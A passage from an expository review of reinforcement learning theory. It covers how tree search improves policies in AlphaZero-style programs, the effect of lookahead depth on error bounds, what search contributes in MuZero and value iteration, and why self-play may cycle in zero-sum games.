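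Frankston and Howard give an example with the same structure. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 and right gives 2. Under a policy that picks at random, going right is worth −0.5, so the greedy step of policy iteration goes left at first and needs another round to correct the mistake. A search improves the second choice while it is still evaluating the first. With 1,003 simulations, their method estimates the value of going right at 1.98 and chooses it 98.4% of the time. In this sense, a search can carry out several rounds of policy iteration at once, but only for the positions in its tree.

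### Testing the exact solution

If visit counts only approximate the solution to Grill and colleagues' problem, then using the exact solution should work better, especially when simulations are scarce. With 18 actions, the usual number in Atari, their bound on the approximation error is 0.74 after 5 simulations and 0.25 after 50. They tested this prediction on a scaled-down MuZero by using the exact solution instead of visit counts to choose moves inside the tree, choose moves in the game, and train the network.

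In Ms Pacman, over eight runs, the modified program did only marginally better than ordinary MuZero with 50 simulations per move. With 5, it learned much faster and ended well ahead, although both programs did worse than they had with 50. Their performance became comparable at about 24 simulations. The pattern was the same over three runs on Cheetah Run, a simulated robot task with effectively 30 actions. The settings had been tuned for ordinary MuZero on Ms Pacman, so if anything they should have favoured it.

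Grill and colleagues made the three replacements one at a time. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from training the network on the exact solution, as expected if coarse visit counts make poor targets. With 50, that change no longer helped noticeably, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from using the exact solution to choose moves inside the tree. This is also consistent with coarse counts being the problem, because positions deep in the tree get few visits even in a long search.

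Frankston and Howard went further and dropped PUCT. Their program distributes simulations according to the prior and computes the exact solution at each position, working from the leaves back to the root. This lets it evaluate positions in large batches, which often makes a single search more than 40 times faster. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, their networks took about a third of the time to match those trained with ordinary search. So the loop does not depend on PUCT's way of choosing simulations, at least in these smaller games.

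### When a short search makes the policy worse

In the three-move position, every search of up to 15 simulations produced a policy with a lower expected value than the prior. The values were all correct, but the best move had few visits or none, so the network would have learned to play it even less often. Computing Grill and colleagues' exact solution does not fully solve this. After 14 simulations, its expected value is 0.167, still slightly below the prior's 0.170, because the search counts the untried move C's value as 0.

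Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that the noise AlphaZero adds to the prior before a search doesn't guarantee improvement either. The noise makes the program try more moves, but it can also worsen a prior that was already optimal. Their remedy, Gumbel AlphaZero, changes both how the program picks moves to examine and what the network learns from them.

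The program adds an independent random number g(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's prior probability. This distribution has a convenient property: the move with the highest total is a random sample from the prior. The n moves with the highest totals are a sample of n different moves. The program evaluates those n moves and then plays the one with the highest

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a)),

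where σ is any increasing function.

The proof of improvement starts by leaving out σ(Q(a)). The program would then play the move with the highest total of the remaining terms, and its average result would equal the prior's expected value. Adding σ(Q(a)) can change the choice only to a move whose value is at least as high. The program therefore does at least as well for every draw of the random numbers, and so on average.

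In the three-move position with two simulations, the method gives an expected value of 0.29 if σ is steep enough that the values determine the choice. AlphaZero uses its first two simulations on A, which gives an expected value of 0.10.

In real games one visit is not enough to judge a move, so the program allocates its simulations by sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, it runs four phases of about 50 simulations each. In each phase it divides the simulations equally among the remaining moves, then drops the worse half.

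To build a training target, Danihelka and colleagues give each unvisited move the prior policy's overall value, so its advantage is zero, and then apply the mirror descent formula. In the example, C gets a value of 0.17 after 14 simulations. Multiplying the prior by exp(10Q) gives probabilities of 37%, 50% and 12%, and an expected value of 0.20. They prove that with exact values this target is never worse than the prior. A visited move becomes more likely relative to the unvisited moves if its value is above the prior policy's average, and less likely if it is below.

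The experiments agree with the theory. On a 9-by-9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. Each result comes from two runs, and all programs used 800 simulations per move when tested. In Ms Pacman, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, though Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that it could learn an effective policy with 6. In full-size Go and in chess, with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions did about as well as the originals or somewhat better.

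The improvement guarantee matters when there are few simulations relative to the number of moves. AlphaZero lacked the guarantee but usually ran enough simulations to work without it.

### Search with particles

Tree search is slow on modern hardware because each simulation depends on the results of the ones before it. Recent work has therefore turned to sequential Monte Carlo, which runs many simulated players, called particles, in parallel. Each particle picks its moves from the network's policy. Its weight grows when it picks a move that an improved policy would choose more often than the network does, and shrinks when the improved policy would choose that move less often. The program periodically copies heavy particles and drops light ones. The new policy gives each first move a probability proportional to the total weight of the surviving particles that began with it.

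Oren and colleagues prove, in their paper on the twice-sequential method, that the policy this procedure is meant to approximate is an improvement if the model and the values are exact. They also prove that this policy gets better with each additional step of depth until no further improvement is possible. In their experiments, however, the standard particle method got worse with depth. After enough rounds of copying and dropping particles, all the survivors descend from the same first move, so searching deeper can no longer change the decision. The theorem applies to the policy being approximated, and a few particles may approximate it badly.

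Their own method keeps a running average of the values found for each first move and divides the particles among the moves by sequential halving. It did improve with depth. With about 24 evaluations per move, it learned about as well as Gumbel AlphaZero or better on a set of puzzles and simulated robots, except on Rubik's Cube, where it caught up only by the end of training.

De Vries and colleagues put a trust region inside the search. Their particles follow the highest-value policy whose KL divergence from the prior is at most a set fraction of the greedy policy's divergence. If the best move has a prior probability of 10%, the greedy policy's divergence is 2.3, so a fraction of 0.1 allows 0.23, which is 23 times TRPO's usual limit. The trust region helped most with few particles. At small budgets, mixing the prior and values beat using either alone on average, but only slightly, and the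 best fraction varied widely between tasks.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* keeps the tree and sends several particles through it at once. In its ablations on small-board Go, when several particles reached the same new position, counting them as one network evaluation instead of several made the program stronger. In a training run with four particles, the program needed fewer games than Gumbel AlphaZero's search, but it also did four times as many evaluations per move. When Oren and colleagues cut the number of training positions to a quarter to compensate, the advantage disappeared.

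### When the values are wrong

All these guarantees of improvement assume exact values. As Oren and colleagues note, a policy that looks better according to approximate values may not be better in the actual game.

Suppose the network values C at 0.5 in the three-move position, but its true value is −0.5. The prior then has a true expected value of 0.07. After 100 simulations, the policy's estimated expected value has risen from 0.17 to 0.42, but its true expected value has fallen to −0.35. After 800, the true value is about −0.45. PUCT, Grill and colleagues' exact solution and the Gumbel method would all make this mistake, because each improves the policy according to the network's values, which are wrong here.

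The damage is limited, for the same reason as in the classical bound. If every value estimate is within ε of the true value, a step that looks like an improvement can lower the true value by at most 2ε in any one position. Over a game in which the program makes 40 moves against a fixed opponent, the total reduction is at most 80ε. Outcomes range from −1 to 1, so the bound is vacuous unless ε is below 0.025.

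Danihelka and colleagues found some evidence that trusting the values too much is harmful in practice. On the Atari game Beam Rider, Gumbel MuZero did worse when they made σ so steep that the values overrode the prior. This may be partly because a single screen does not show everything that matters in the game, so the same hidden state can call for different moves. MuZero's learned model is a further source of error, because even an endless search would find only the best move in the game that the model describes.

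In a real search, unlike in the example, the value returned for C can change between visits, because each visit goes a little further and adds the network's evaluation of a later position. If C loses a piece three moves later and the network gives the position a low value once the piece is gone, the average for C starts to fall when the simulations reach that position. The search then corrects both the values and the policy, if it reaches far enough and the network evaluates the later positions more accurately than the earlier one.

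## How much lookahead is needed, in theory and in trained systems?

A deeper search relies less on the value function because it replaces more of the estimated future with moves it has examined. The theory of lookahead starts from an idealised search that examines every sequence of h moves. It adds the rewards along each sequence to the value estimate of the final state, plays the first move of the best sequence, and searches again from the next state. This is the h-step greedy policy, and with h = 1 it is the ordinary greedy policy. AlphaZero follows promising moves much further than others, so its tree has no fixed depth and the theory describes it only loosely.

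### What extra depth guarantees

*Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) replaces the greedy policy in policy iteration with this one and proves that, if the current policy's values are exact, the new policy is at least as good from every state. After each move, the next search reaches one step further into the future than the last. It can always use the old policy's action for that extra step, which would leave the expected total unchanged. The best total it finds is therefore never lower than the one the previous search calculated from that point on.

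They also proved that each round reduces the shortfall from the optimum to at most γʰ times its previous size. With γ = 0.99, reducing the shortfall from 100 to 1 takes at most 459 rounds at depth 1 and 46 at depth 10. Needing fewer rounds does not by itself reduce the total lookahead, since 46 rounds of ten steps each are 460 steps.

Now suppose that the estimates are within ε of the optimal values and the program uses them only once, to play. The search works backwards from the end of each sequence, and every step shrinks the error by a factor of at least γ. By the time the program compares its first moves, the values of the next states are within γʰ⁻¹ε of the truth. Putting this into the bound for a one-step greedy choice gives

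loss ≤ 2γʰε / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε is 198 at depth 1 and about 181 at depth 10. It takes a depth of 70 to halve the depth-1 value. Few people would spend the computation on lookahead if this were its only benefit.

The bound can be far too pessimistic, as in the toymaker example. The toymaker's wrong estimates put the value of the successful state only 7.4 above that of the unsuccessful one, when the true gap is 9.9, so the one-step greedy policy cancels all spending. A two-step search first uses those estimates to recalculate the gap. Whether or not the toymaker spends, the rewards in the two states differ by 9 and the chances of success in the next period differ by 0.1, so the new gap is 9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 7.4 ≈ 9.7, which is accurate enough for the toymaker to keep spending. The true loss falls from 6.7 to zero, while the bound falls only from 22.5 to about 20.

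The error shrinks so fast here because the toymaker's current state has little effect on the probabilities of the next one. A move in Go or chess has only one outcome, so errors there don't average out in this way.

### Errors over many rounds

Depth helps the guarantee more when errors recur in every round of training. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the shortfall is eventually at most

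(2γʰε + δ) / ((1−γ)(1−γʰ)),

where ε limits the error of each evaluation and δ the error of the search itself. With γ = 0.99 and a perfect search, the factor in front of ε falls from 19,800 at depth 1 to about 1,890 at depth 10. For ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls from 198 to 19, so it is no longer vacuous. Most of the gain comes from the factor 1−γʰ. A round at depth 10 removes almost 10% of the damage left over from earlier rounds, compared with 1% at depth 1, so less of it accumulates.

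However, greater depth does little to offset errors in the search. If δ is also 0.01, it adds about 10 to the bound at depth 10. Large games can't be searched exhaustively, so δ may well be the larger problem.

The guarantee also requires training to use the values the search found. A program might instead evaluate its new policy by following it for m steps and adding its old value estimate for the state it reaches. The distance from the optimal values can then grow by a factor of γᵐ + γʰ, which is 1.89 for m = 1 and h = 10. Efroni and colleagues constructed an MDP in which this happens. Starting the evaluation from the search's values for the next states reduces the factor to γʰ. In their grid-world experiments without noise, the version that ignored the search's values needed up to ten times as many simulator calls.

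They suggested that AlphaGo Zero could improve in the same way, because it does not train its value network on the values from its search. But it trains on the results of complete games, which corresponds to a very large m, and in their experiments the difference between the two versions shrank as m grew. MuZero's targets for Atari games already include the search's value estimates.

### Games without a discount

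Board games normally have no discount, since a win on move 60 is worth as much as a win on move 20. With γ = 1, γʰ is 1 at every depth, and the bounds above become infinite. An error at the end of a line of play can carry back to the current position without shrinking.

In the worst case, deeper search helps only because games end. In the earlier example of a 40-move game, the limit was a loss of 2ε per move, but a move searched to the end of the game loses nothing. The total loss over the program's own moves is then at most 78ε at depth 1 and 60ε at depth 10. So the contraction argument cannot explain AlphaZero's gains from search, which must depend on something the bound leaves out, such as later positions being easier to judge than earlier ones.

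### Lookahead as a Newton step

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) offers another reason why a little lookahead can help a lot. It treats lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent and solving the resulting simpler equation.

In his main illustration, from control engineering, a controller tries to keep a quantity x at zero. In a version with convenient numbers, x doubles at every step unless the controller applies a correction u, so the next value is 2x + u. Each step has a cost of x² + u², and the controller aims to minimize the total cost, without discounting. The lowest achievable total is Kx² with K ≈ 4.236, so a value estimate is a guess at K.

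For a fixed policy that makes u proportional to x, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a straight line when plotted against K. The policy's true cost is the point where this line crosses the diagonal, because there the two sides of the equation are equal. Choosing the best correction for each K instead gives a curve that runs along the underside of all these lines:

F(K) = 1 + 4K/(1+K).

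The optimal cost is where the curve crosses the diagonal. Acting greedily with respect to a guess K selects the tangent to the curve at K. The true cost of the greedy policy is therefore where this tangent crosses the diagonal, which is the result of one Newton step from K.

Near the solution, the error after a Newton step is proportional to the square of the error before it. Each additional step of lookahead improves the Newton step's starting point by replacing K with F(K). The table gives the true cost of the resulting policy for three guesses.

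| Guess for K | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Infinite | 4.625 | 4.244 |
| 3 | 4.333 | 4.238 | 4.236 |
| 20 | 4.670 | 4.245 | 4.236 |

A guess of 20 is almost five times too high, yet the cost of the one-step policy is only 10% above the optimum. A guess of 0.5 fails at depth 1 because it puts future costs too low, so the controller corrects too weakly and x keeps growing. One-step lookahead works only if the guess is above 1, where the slope of the curve is less than 1. A second step of lookahead raises the guess from 0.5 to 2.3, which is high enough.

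Bertsekas argues that the same holds far beyond this example, and that the region of good starting values generally grows with search depth. Policy iteration repeats Newton steps, which may be one reason it usually needs so few rounds. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a deep enough search gives an exactly optimal policy, however bad the value estimates are.

Bertsekas also says that long lookahead is the main source of AlphaZero's strength and that training is secondary. The geometry makes this plausible but does not establish it, because we can't tell from the geometry whether AlphaZero's network is close enough to the solution in Go for the errors to shrink quickly. He adds that his discussion of stability may not be meaningful for games, and that AlphaZero would fit the framework better if it faced a fixed, predictable opponent.

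### When a crude value function diverges

Efroni and colleagues take the evaluation error ε as given in their bounds. In practice, each round's estimates depend on the previous ones, and errors can grow without limit. Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021) show this in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* with two states whose estimated values are r and 2r, where r is the only parameter. Bertsekas's example of policy oscillation has the same form of estimated values.

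As long as r is positive, the second state looks better, so the one-step greedy policy always goes there, even though the first state has the higher reward. The program evaluates this policy by following it for m steps and adding the estimate for the state it reaches, which is 2r. Both states therefore get a target of 2γᵐr plus some rewards. The new r that best fits both targets is 1.2γᵐ times the old r, plus a positive amount from the rewards.

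With γ = 0.99 and m = 1, r grows by at least 18.8% in every round, although the true values never change by more than a fixed amount. For every m up to 18, r grows without limit. Winnicki and colleagues prove that the algorithm stays bounded if m + h − 1 is large enough (here, at least 19). The requirement depends on how strongly the fitting step can amplify errors, not on the number of states. Either deeper search or longer evaluation can satisfy it, so the theorem sets no minimum search depth.

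AlphaZero avoids this particular danger because it trains its value estimates on the final results of games, which contain no earlier estimates that could feed back into the new ones. The theorem covers only linear value functions, and Winnicki and colleagues leave open how far it extends to neural networks.

### Deep search and cautious updates

When the values are exact, a small step towards the one-step greedy policy is safe, but a small step towards a deeper greedy policy may not be, even though the deeper policy is usually better. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) proved in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that, for any depth h above 1, mixing the old policy with the h-step greedy one guarantees an improvement in every MDP only if the greedy policy has a weight of 1, which means switching to it completely.

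Their counterexample is a walker at the start of a tightrope. The current policy never steps onto the rope, and it would fall if it were on it. A two-step search finds that stepping on and then walking confidently leads to a reward, and switching completely to this plan works. But suppose the walker follows the new policy with probability 0.1 at each decision and the old policy otherwise, and that crossing earns 1 while falling earns −1. Whenever the walker steps onto the rope, it then follows the old policy and falls with probability 0.9, for an average result of −0.8. The old policy alone would have earned 0 by staying off the rope.

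One-step greedy improvement avoids this trap because it evaluates the first step as if the old policy made every later decision, which makes stepping onto the rope look bad. A deeper search assumes that later decisions will improve too, and this assumption fails when the update is cautious. For a related kind of lookahead, Efroni and colleagues therefore use the deeper search's action only in states where its one-step advantage is non-negative, and the one-step greedy action elsewhere.

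This matters for AlphaZero because each update moves its network only part of the way towards the search's policy. Even with exact values, the theorem doesn't guarantee that every update improves the network's own play. This problem affects the complete program less because it searches again at every move instead of playing the network's moves directly. The walker in the example would therefore normally look ahead again once on the rope.

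*Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (Protopapas and Barakat, 2024) shows how a penalised update can still benefit from depth. The method keeps the mirror descent formula but replaces the ordinary action values with those from an h-step search. The shortfall then shrinks by a factor of γʰ per round, as it does with full greedy steps. The guarantee requires steps so large that the penalised update loses almost nothing compared with a full greedy step, and this loss must keep shrinking from round to round. That is consistent with the tightrope, where only a nearly complete switch is safe.

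If the searched values are off by at most b, the eventual shortfall is at most 2b/((1−γ)(1−γʰ)). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000b at depth 1 and about 2,100b at depth 10. But the work per round grows exponentially with depth. With four actions and ten samples of each, a search five steps deep takes on the order of 100 million operations.

On DeepSea, a 64-by-64 grid task, deeper search needed fewer rounds and usually less total computing time. In a harder test, intermediate depths did best. Protopapas and Barakat consider their method closer to AlphaZero than mirror descent without lookahead is, but they know of no proof that AlphaZero converges.

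### What search contributes to MuZero

Search can do three jobs in a trained system: supply better targets for the policy network, choose the moves that generate the training data, and choose moves when the finished program plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these by switching off parts of MuZero on eight tasks: Go on a 9-by-9 board, the puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man and three simulated control tasks. They trained ten versions per task and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

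| Where the program uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for the targets) | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and in play after training | 100% |

Policy iteration theory predicts the gain from better targets. The gain from better training moves is almost as large, but the improvement theorem doesn't explain it, because exact policy iteration evaluates every state regardless of which moves are played. Bounds based on average error would account for this gain in the coefficient that compares the training states with the states that matter, but nobody can calculate that coefficient for an Atari game.

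Search after training added little on most tasks, but it was crucial for Go and for Acrobot, in which the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum. On the seven tasks other than Go, programs that searched during play did 7.4 percentage points better than programs that played the network's moves directly.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree during training, while keeping the number of simulations the same. Depth made little difference on most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms Pacman, but even in Go and Sokoban a limit of two steps gave reasonable results. These scores measure how well the network plays without search, so they don't show that two steps would be enough when the program also searches during play.

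More search could also lower scores. When the trained programs ran 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, their median score fell 4.7 points below normal. Errors in MuZero's learned model may explain this, because they build up over long simulated sequences.

Errors in the value network can also hurt performance. When breadth-first search, which examines every move to the same depth, replaced the tree search, performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, trying every possible action and picking the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than following the policy network. The value estimates were probably least accurate after actions that the policy rarely takes. An exhaustive search considers all of those actions, so it can pick one only because its value is overestimated.

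The h-step theorems describe this kind of exhaustive search, so MuZero does better with a search that departs from the theory. This result is consistent with the theorems, which allow for losses in proportion to the largest error in any state. That error can be huge in states the program seldom visits, and AlphaZero-style search avoids many of those states by following the policy network.

### Learning accurate values without tree search

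If search matters mainly in training, a method that trains the values with less computation might do as well. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) tests a program that never builds a tree during training. For each position, the program uses its network to evaluate the position after every legal move, reverses the sign of each value because the opponent moves next, and takes the highest result as its training target. It plays against itself, usually choosing the move it rates highest and otherwise a random one.

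This is value iteration with a neural network. With exact calculations, it would solve a game of at most h moves in h rounds. But it uses a network, learns from its own estimates, and trains on games whose moves are partly random, a combination known to cause divergence. Even so, it never diverged in 20 training runs on Connect Four and 20 on 7-by-7 Hex.

Perfect solvers exist for both Connect Four and Hex, so the team could measure the true errors in the learned values. They trained their own version of AlphaZero with the same number of positions and network updates as value iteration, using between 32 and 512 simulations per move. Value iteration learned more accurate values than AlphaZero at every setting. The team then played value iteration, with one-step lookahead, against the AlphaZero version with 512 simulations, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Value iteration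 scored −0.09 on Connect Four and +0.38 on Hex, which has no draws, so it won about 69% of the Hex games. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero.

Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the targets. AlphaZero learns to predict the results of games between imperfect players, while the team measured accuracy against perfect play, so even a network that predicted those results perfectly would show some error. But when the team replaced AlphaZero's values with those from value iteration, AlphaZero's search also made fewer mistakes against the perfect solvers at every search budget they tried.

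The result was different on two larger games, Othello and 9-by-9 Go, where the opponent was MiniZero, an independently developed AlphaZero program with 200 simulations per move. Value iteration trained stably and kept improving, but with one-step lookahead it remained weaker than MiniZero. Yet MiniZero's search played better with the values from value iteration than with its own. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values. This seems to conflict with the MuZero results, in which search contributed most during training. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Hamrick and colleagues measured the whole program's score, and MuZero also has to learn the rules.

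The classical bound has the same form for value iteration and policy iteration, so the theory gave no reason to expect either to perform better. Boige and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that errors partly cancel in two-player games because the value's sign changes at every move, so an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other.

The experiments also did not include chess or full-size Go. Connect Four has about 10¹² positions and 7-by-7 Hex about 10²², while full-size Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. The results therefore show that AlphaZero's search is not necessary for learning good values in small games, but not that value iteration would have produced a program as strong as AlphaZero in chess or full-size Go.

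### Trading search for training

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the complete program. Taken literally, that means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. The policy improvement theorem does not predict the size of this gap.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how search and training trade off in AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. Over a wide range, ten times as much computing power in training raised the best achievable rating by about 500 Elo points. Each increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. With ten times as much training, a program needed about a fifteenth of the search at play time to reach the same strength. In these games, training was at least as important as lookahead, whereas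 Bertsekas treats it as secondary.

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar regularities in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). They trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, another game in which players try to get their pieces in a row. They measured playing strength so that the ratio of two programs' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Strength grew as a power of the number of network parameters, and also as a power of training compute when the network was the best size for that amount of compute. The exponents were nearly the same in both games.

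The lookahead bound does imply its own power law. With b legal moves per position, an exhaustive search of N positions reaches a depth h of about log N / log b, so γʰ falls as a power of N. But for b = 80, roughly the number of moves on a 9-by-9 Hex board, ten times as much search lowers the bound by only about 0.5% when γ = 0.99, and not at all when there is no discount.

The bounds are even less informative about training, because they take the error of the value function as given and do not describe how fast it falls as the network grows or trains for longer. They also limit the loss in expected value, which does not determine the odds of beating a particular opponent. No theorem in this line of work predicts the 500 points, the trade-off between training and search, or the exponents.

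## Why does self-play make progress instead of going in circles?

The policy improvement theorem does not guarantee that self-play makes a program stronger, because it requires a fixed environment and in self-play the opponent keeps changing. The theorem ensures only that the new version does at least as well as the old one against the old opponent.

### Beating the last version

Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version plays the best reply to the one before. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock. The program is back where it started after three updates, even though each new version wins every game against the previous one.

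A better measure of progress is exploitability, the average winnings of an opponent who knows the policy and replies to it as well as possible. If a win counts as 1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and so do always playing paper and always playing scissors. Playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing policy, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium.

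Self-play can still cycle when the steps are small. Suppose the program plays rock slightly too often and takes penalised greedy steps against itself with η = 0.1. It shifts towards paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each step takes it about 0.17% further from the equilibrium. Halving η cuts this drift to a quarter but does not reverse it.

### When greedy self-play must succeed

In chess and Go, the players take turns, see the whole board and leave nothing to chance. Greedy self-play with exact values always reaches perfect play in such games if they have a maximum length. A single policy chooses the moves for both sides. In each round, the program works out the result from every position if both sides follow the policy. It then changes the policy to choose, in every position, the move with the best result for the player whose turn it is. After k rounds, the policy plays perfectly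 in every position from which the game must end within k moves.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game, where the result is known. Suppose the claim holds after k rounds, so the values are correct in all positions at most k moves from the end. From a position at most k+1 moves from the end, every move leads to one of those positions, so the greedy choice is perfect. The same is true of every later choice in the game, so the claim holds after k+1 rounds. If no game lasts more than 300 moves, the program plays perfectly after 300 rounds.

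Policy iteration for a single agent never makes the policy worse, but self-play can temporarily do so. Suppose White can take a draw or set a trap that wins if Black replies badly and loses if Black replies well. White's initial policy takes the draw, and Black's would reply badly to the trap. The greedy step makes White set the trap, because it wins against Black's old policy, but the same step corrects Black's reply. White now loses, and returns to the draw only in the next round.

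AlphaZero's games meet the proof's conditions on the rules if their length is limited, but AlphaZero does not meet the other conditions, because its values and improvement steps are inexact. It also learns only from positions that its own games and searches reach, while the proof needs correct values in every position near the end of the game, including those that both sides usually avoid. If self-play rarely produces some kind of position, the network gets little training that would correct its mistakes there.

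The guarantee is also weak in the early rounds. After 100 of the 300 rounds, it covers only the last 100 moves of a game, so the program could still play the opening terribly. The guarantee therefore does not explain why AlphaGo Zero was already strong long before it could have been perfect.

### When positions can recur

The proof fails if a game can return to an earlier position indefinitely, because there is then no last move to work back from. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) reviews a method for such games called naive policy iteration, which improves both players at once. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed it in 1969, but van der Wal in 1978 and Condon in 1990 gave examples in which it never converges.

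*Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) gives an example with a single state. The version below reverses the signs and expresses discounting as a chance that the game ends. In each round, two players, a payer and a collector, choose an option at the same time, and the payer pays the collector.

| | Payer picks 1 | Payer picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collector picks 1 | Pays 3, game continues with probability 75% | Pays 6, game continues with probability 25% |
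| Collector picks 2 | Pays 2, game continues with probability 75% | Pays 1, game continues with probability 75% |

If both players always pick option 1, the collector's expected total is 3/(1−0.75) = 12. The greedy step uses 12 as the value of continuing and finds the pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing alone. That pair is option 2 for both, with an estimated total of 1 + 0.75 × 12 = 10. But if both always pick option 2, the total is actually 1/(1−0.75) = 4. With 4 as the value of continuing, the greedy step returns both players to option 1, so the value alternates between 12 and 4 forever. The true value of the game is 8, with the collector picking option 1 and the payer picking option 2.

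The Hoffman–Karp method avoids the cycle by improving only one player. It evaluates the collector's policy against the payer's best reply, which might take a full run of policy iteration to find. If the collector always picks option 2, the payer's best reply is option 2, and the value is 4. The greedy step then moves the collector to option 1, and the payer's best reply is still option 2, which gives the correct value of 8. According to *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012), Hoffman and Karp published the method in 1966 for a class of games scored by average payoff, and Denardo independently proposed a discounted version in 1967.

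For discounted games in which the players take turns, *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) proves that the policy's worst-case result never falls from one round to the next, and keeps rising until the policy is optimal. The short proof amounts to applying the performance difference lemma to both players. On the improving player's turns, the greedy step picks moves with an advantage of at least zero. On the opponent's turns, every move has an advantage of at least zero for the improving player, because the opponent was already making the most damaging moves. So the advantages along the path cannot add up to a loss, whatever reply the opponent finds to the new policy. *Simple Stochastic Games* (Srivathsan) proves a similar result without a discount for games that are certain to end.

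The drawback is that finding a best reply in every round takes a lot of computation. In Go, it would mean training an opponent to beat the current program before each update. AlphaZero instead improves both sides at once, as naive policy iteration does. The proof that this works in games of limited length requires exact values.

### What errors and lookahead change

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extended the classical error bound to Hoffman–Karp with inexact steps. If each evaluation is within ε of the truth and each greedy step within ε′ of the best, the policy's worst-case result is eventually at most

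(2γε + ε′) / (1−γ)²

below the value of the game. With perfect greedy steps, this is the same as the bound for a single agent. The version for average errors has a coefficient that depends on every sequence of policies either player could follow, so a second player can only make it larger.

The bound can hold without a discount if, whatever the players do, the game has some minimum chance of ending within a fixed number of moves, which a limit on game length guarantees. But ε is defined in terms of how well the policy does against its best opponent, while AlphaZero learns how well it does against itself. Even a network that predicted the results of its own games perfectly could therefore have a large ε.

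Winnicki and Srikant showed that lookahead can rescue naive policy iteration. Their program searches H steps ahead, with both players choosing their best moves, before it picks the new pair of policies. It then evaluates this pair by following it for m steps. The method converges if

γ^(H−1) × [1 + 2(1+γᵐ)/(1−γ)] < 1.

In the collector's game, a three-step search finds the right pair from either point in the cycle if the program evaluates each pair exactly. The theorem's condition requires nine steps, because the game's effective discount is 0.75. It requires 30 steps for γ = 0.9 and 529 for γ = 0.99, which is longer than most games of Go. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter searches may work. Winnicki and Srikant cite AlphaZero as evidence that lookahead is practical, but its selective search is very different from the exhaustive search in the theorem.

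### Does the structure of real games prevent cycles?

Another explanation is that, in the games people care about, beating the last version usually means playing better. In 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split a game's results into a transitive part, which player ratings predict, and a cyclic part, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose program A beats B by an average of 0.4 points per game, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1. Each program's rating is its average result against all three, counting a game against itself as a draw. The ratings are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The differences between them predict that A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1, and C loses to A by 0.2. The cyclic part of the results is what remains after subtracting these predictions: A does 0.3 better than predicted against B, as does B against C and C against A.

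If self-play moves from C to B and then to A, the rating rises each time. But the next step could be back to C, which beats A even though it has the lowest rating of the three. With no cyclic part, every version that beat the last one would have a higher rating, so self-play could not go backwards.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proposes that the amount of cycling depends on the level of play. The height of the spinning top is playing strength, and its width, which is greatest in the middle and small at both ends, is the number of cycles at that strength. Perfect players cannot form a cycle because they can only break even with each other. In the middle, players can have many different weaknesses, and each style may exploit another.

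They proved that a wide class of games has this shape and found it in nine real games. They looked for groups of similarly strong strategies that beat one another in cycles, and took larger groups as a sign of more cycling. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform, with the most cycling in the middle of the rating range. However, the groups there may be larger partly because more players have middling ratings.

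Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that training needs a population of different opponents, large enough to cover the cycles at a given level. A program that has to beat rock, paper and scissors players together can't succeed by switching between the three. The spinning top explains why cycles should matter less near perfect play, but not how AlphaZero got through the middle levels, where cycles are most common, by playing only against its latest version.

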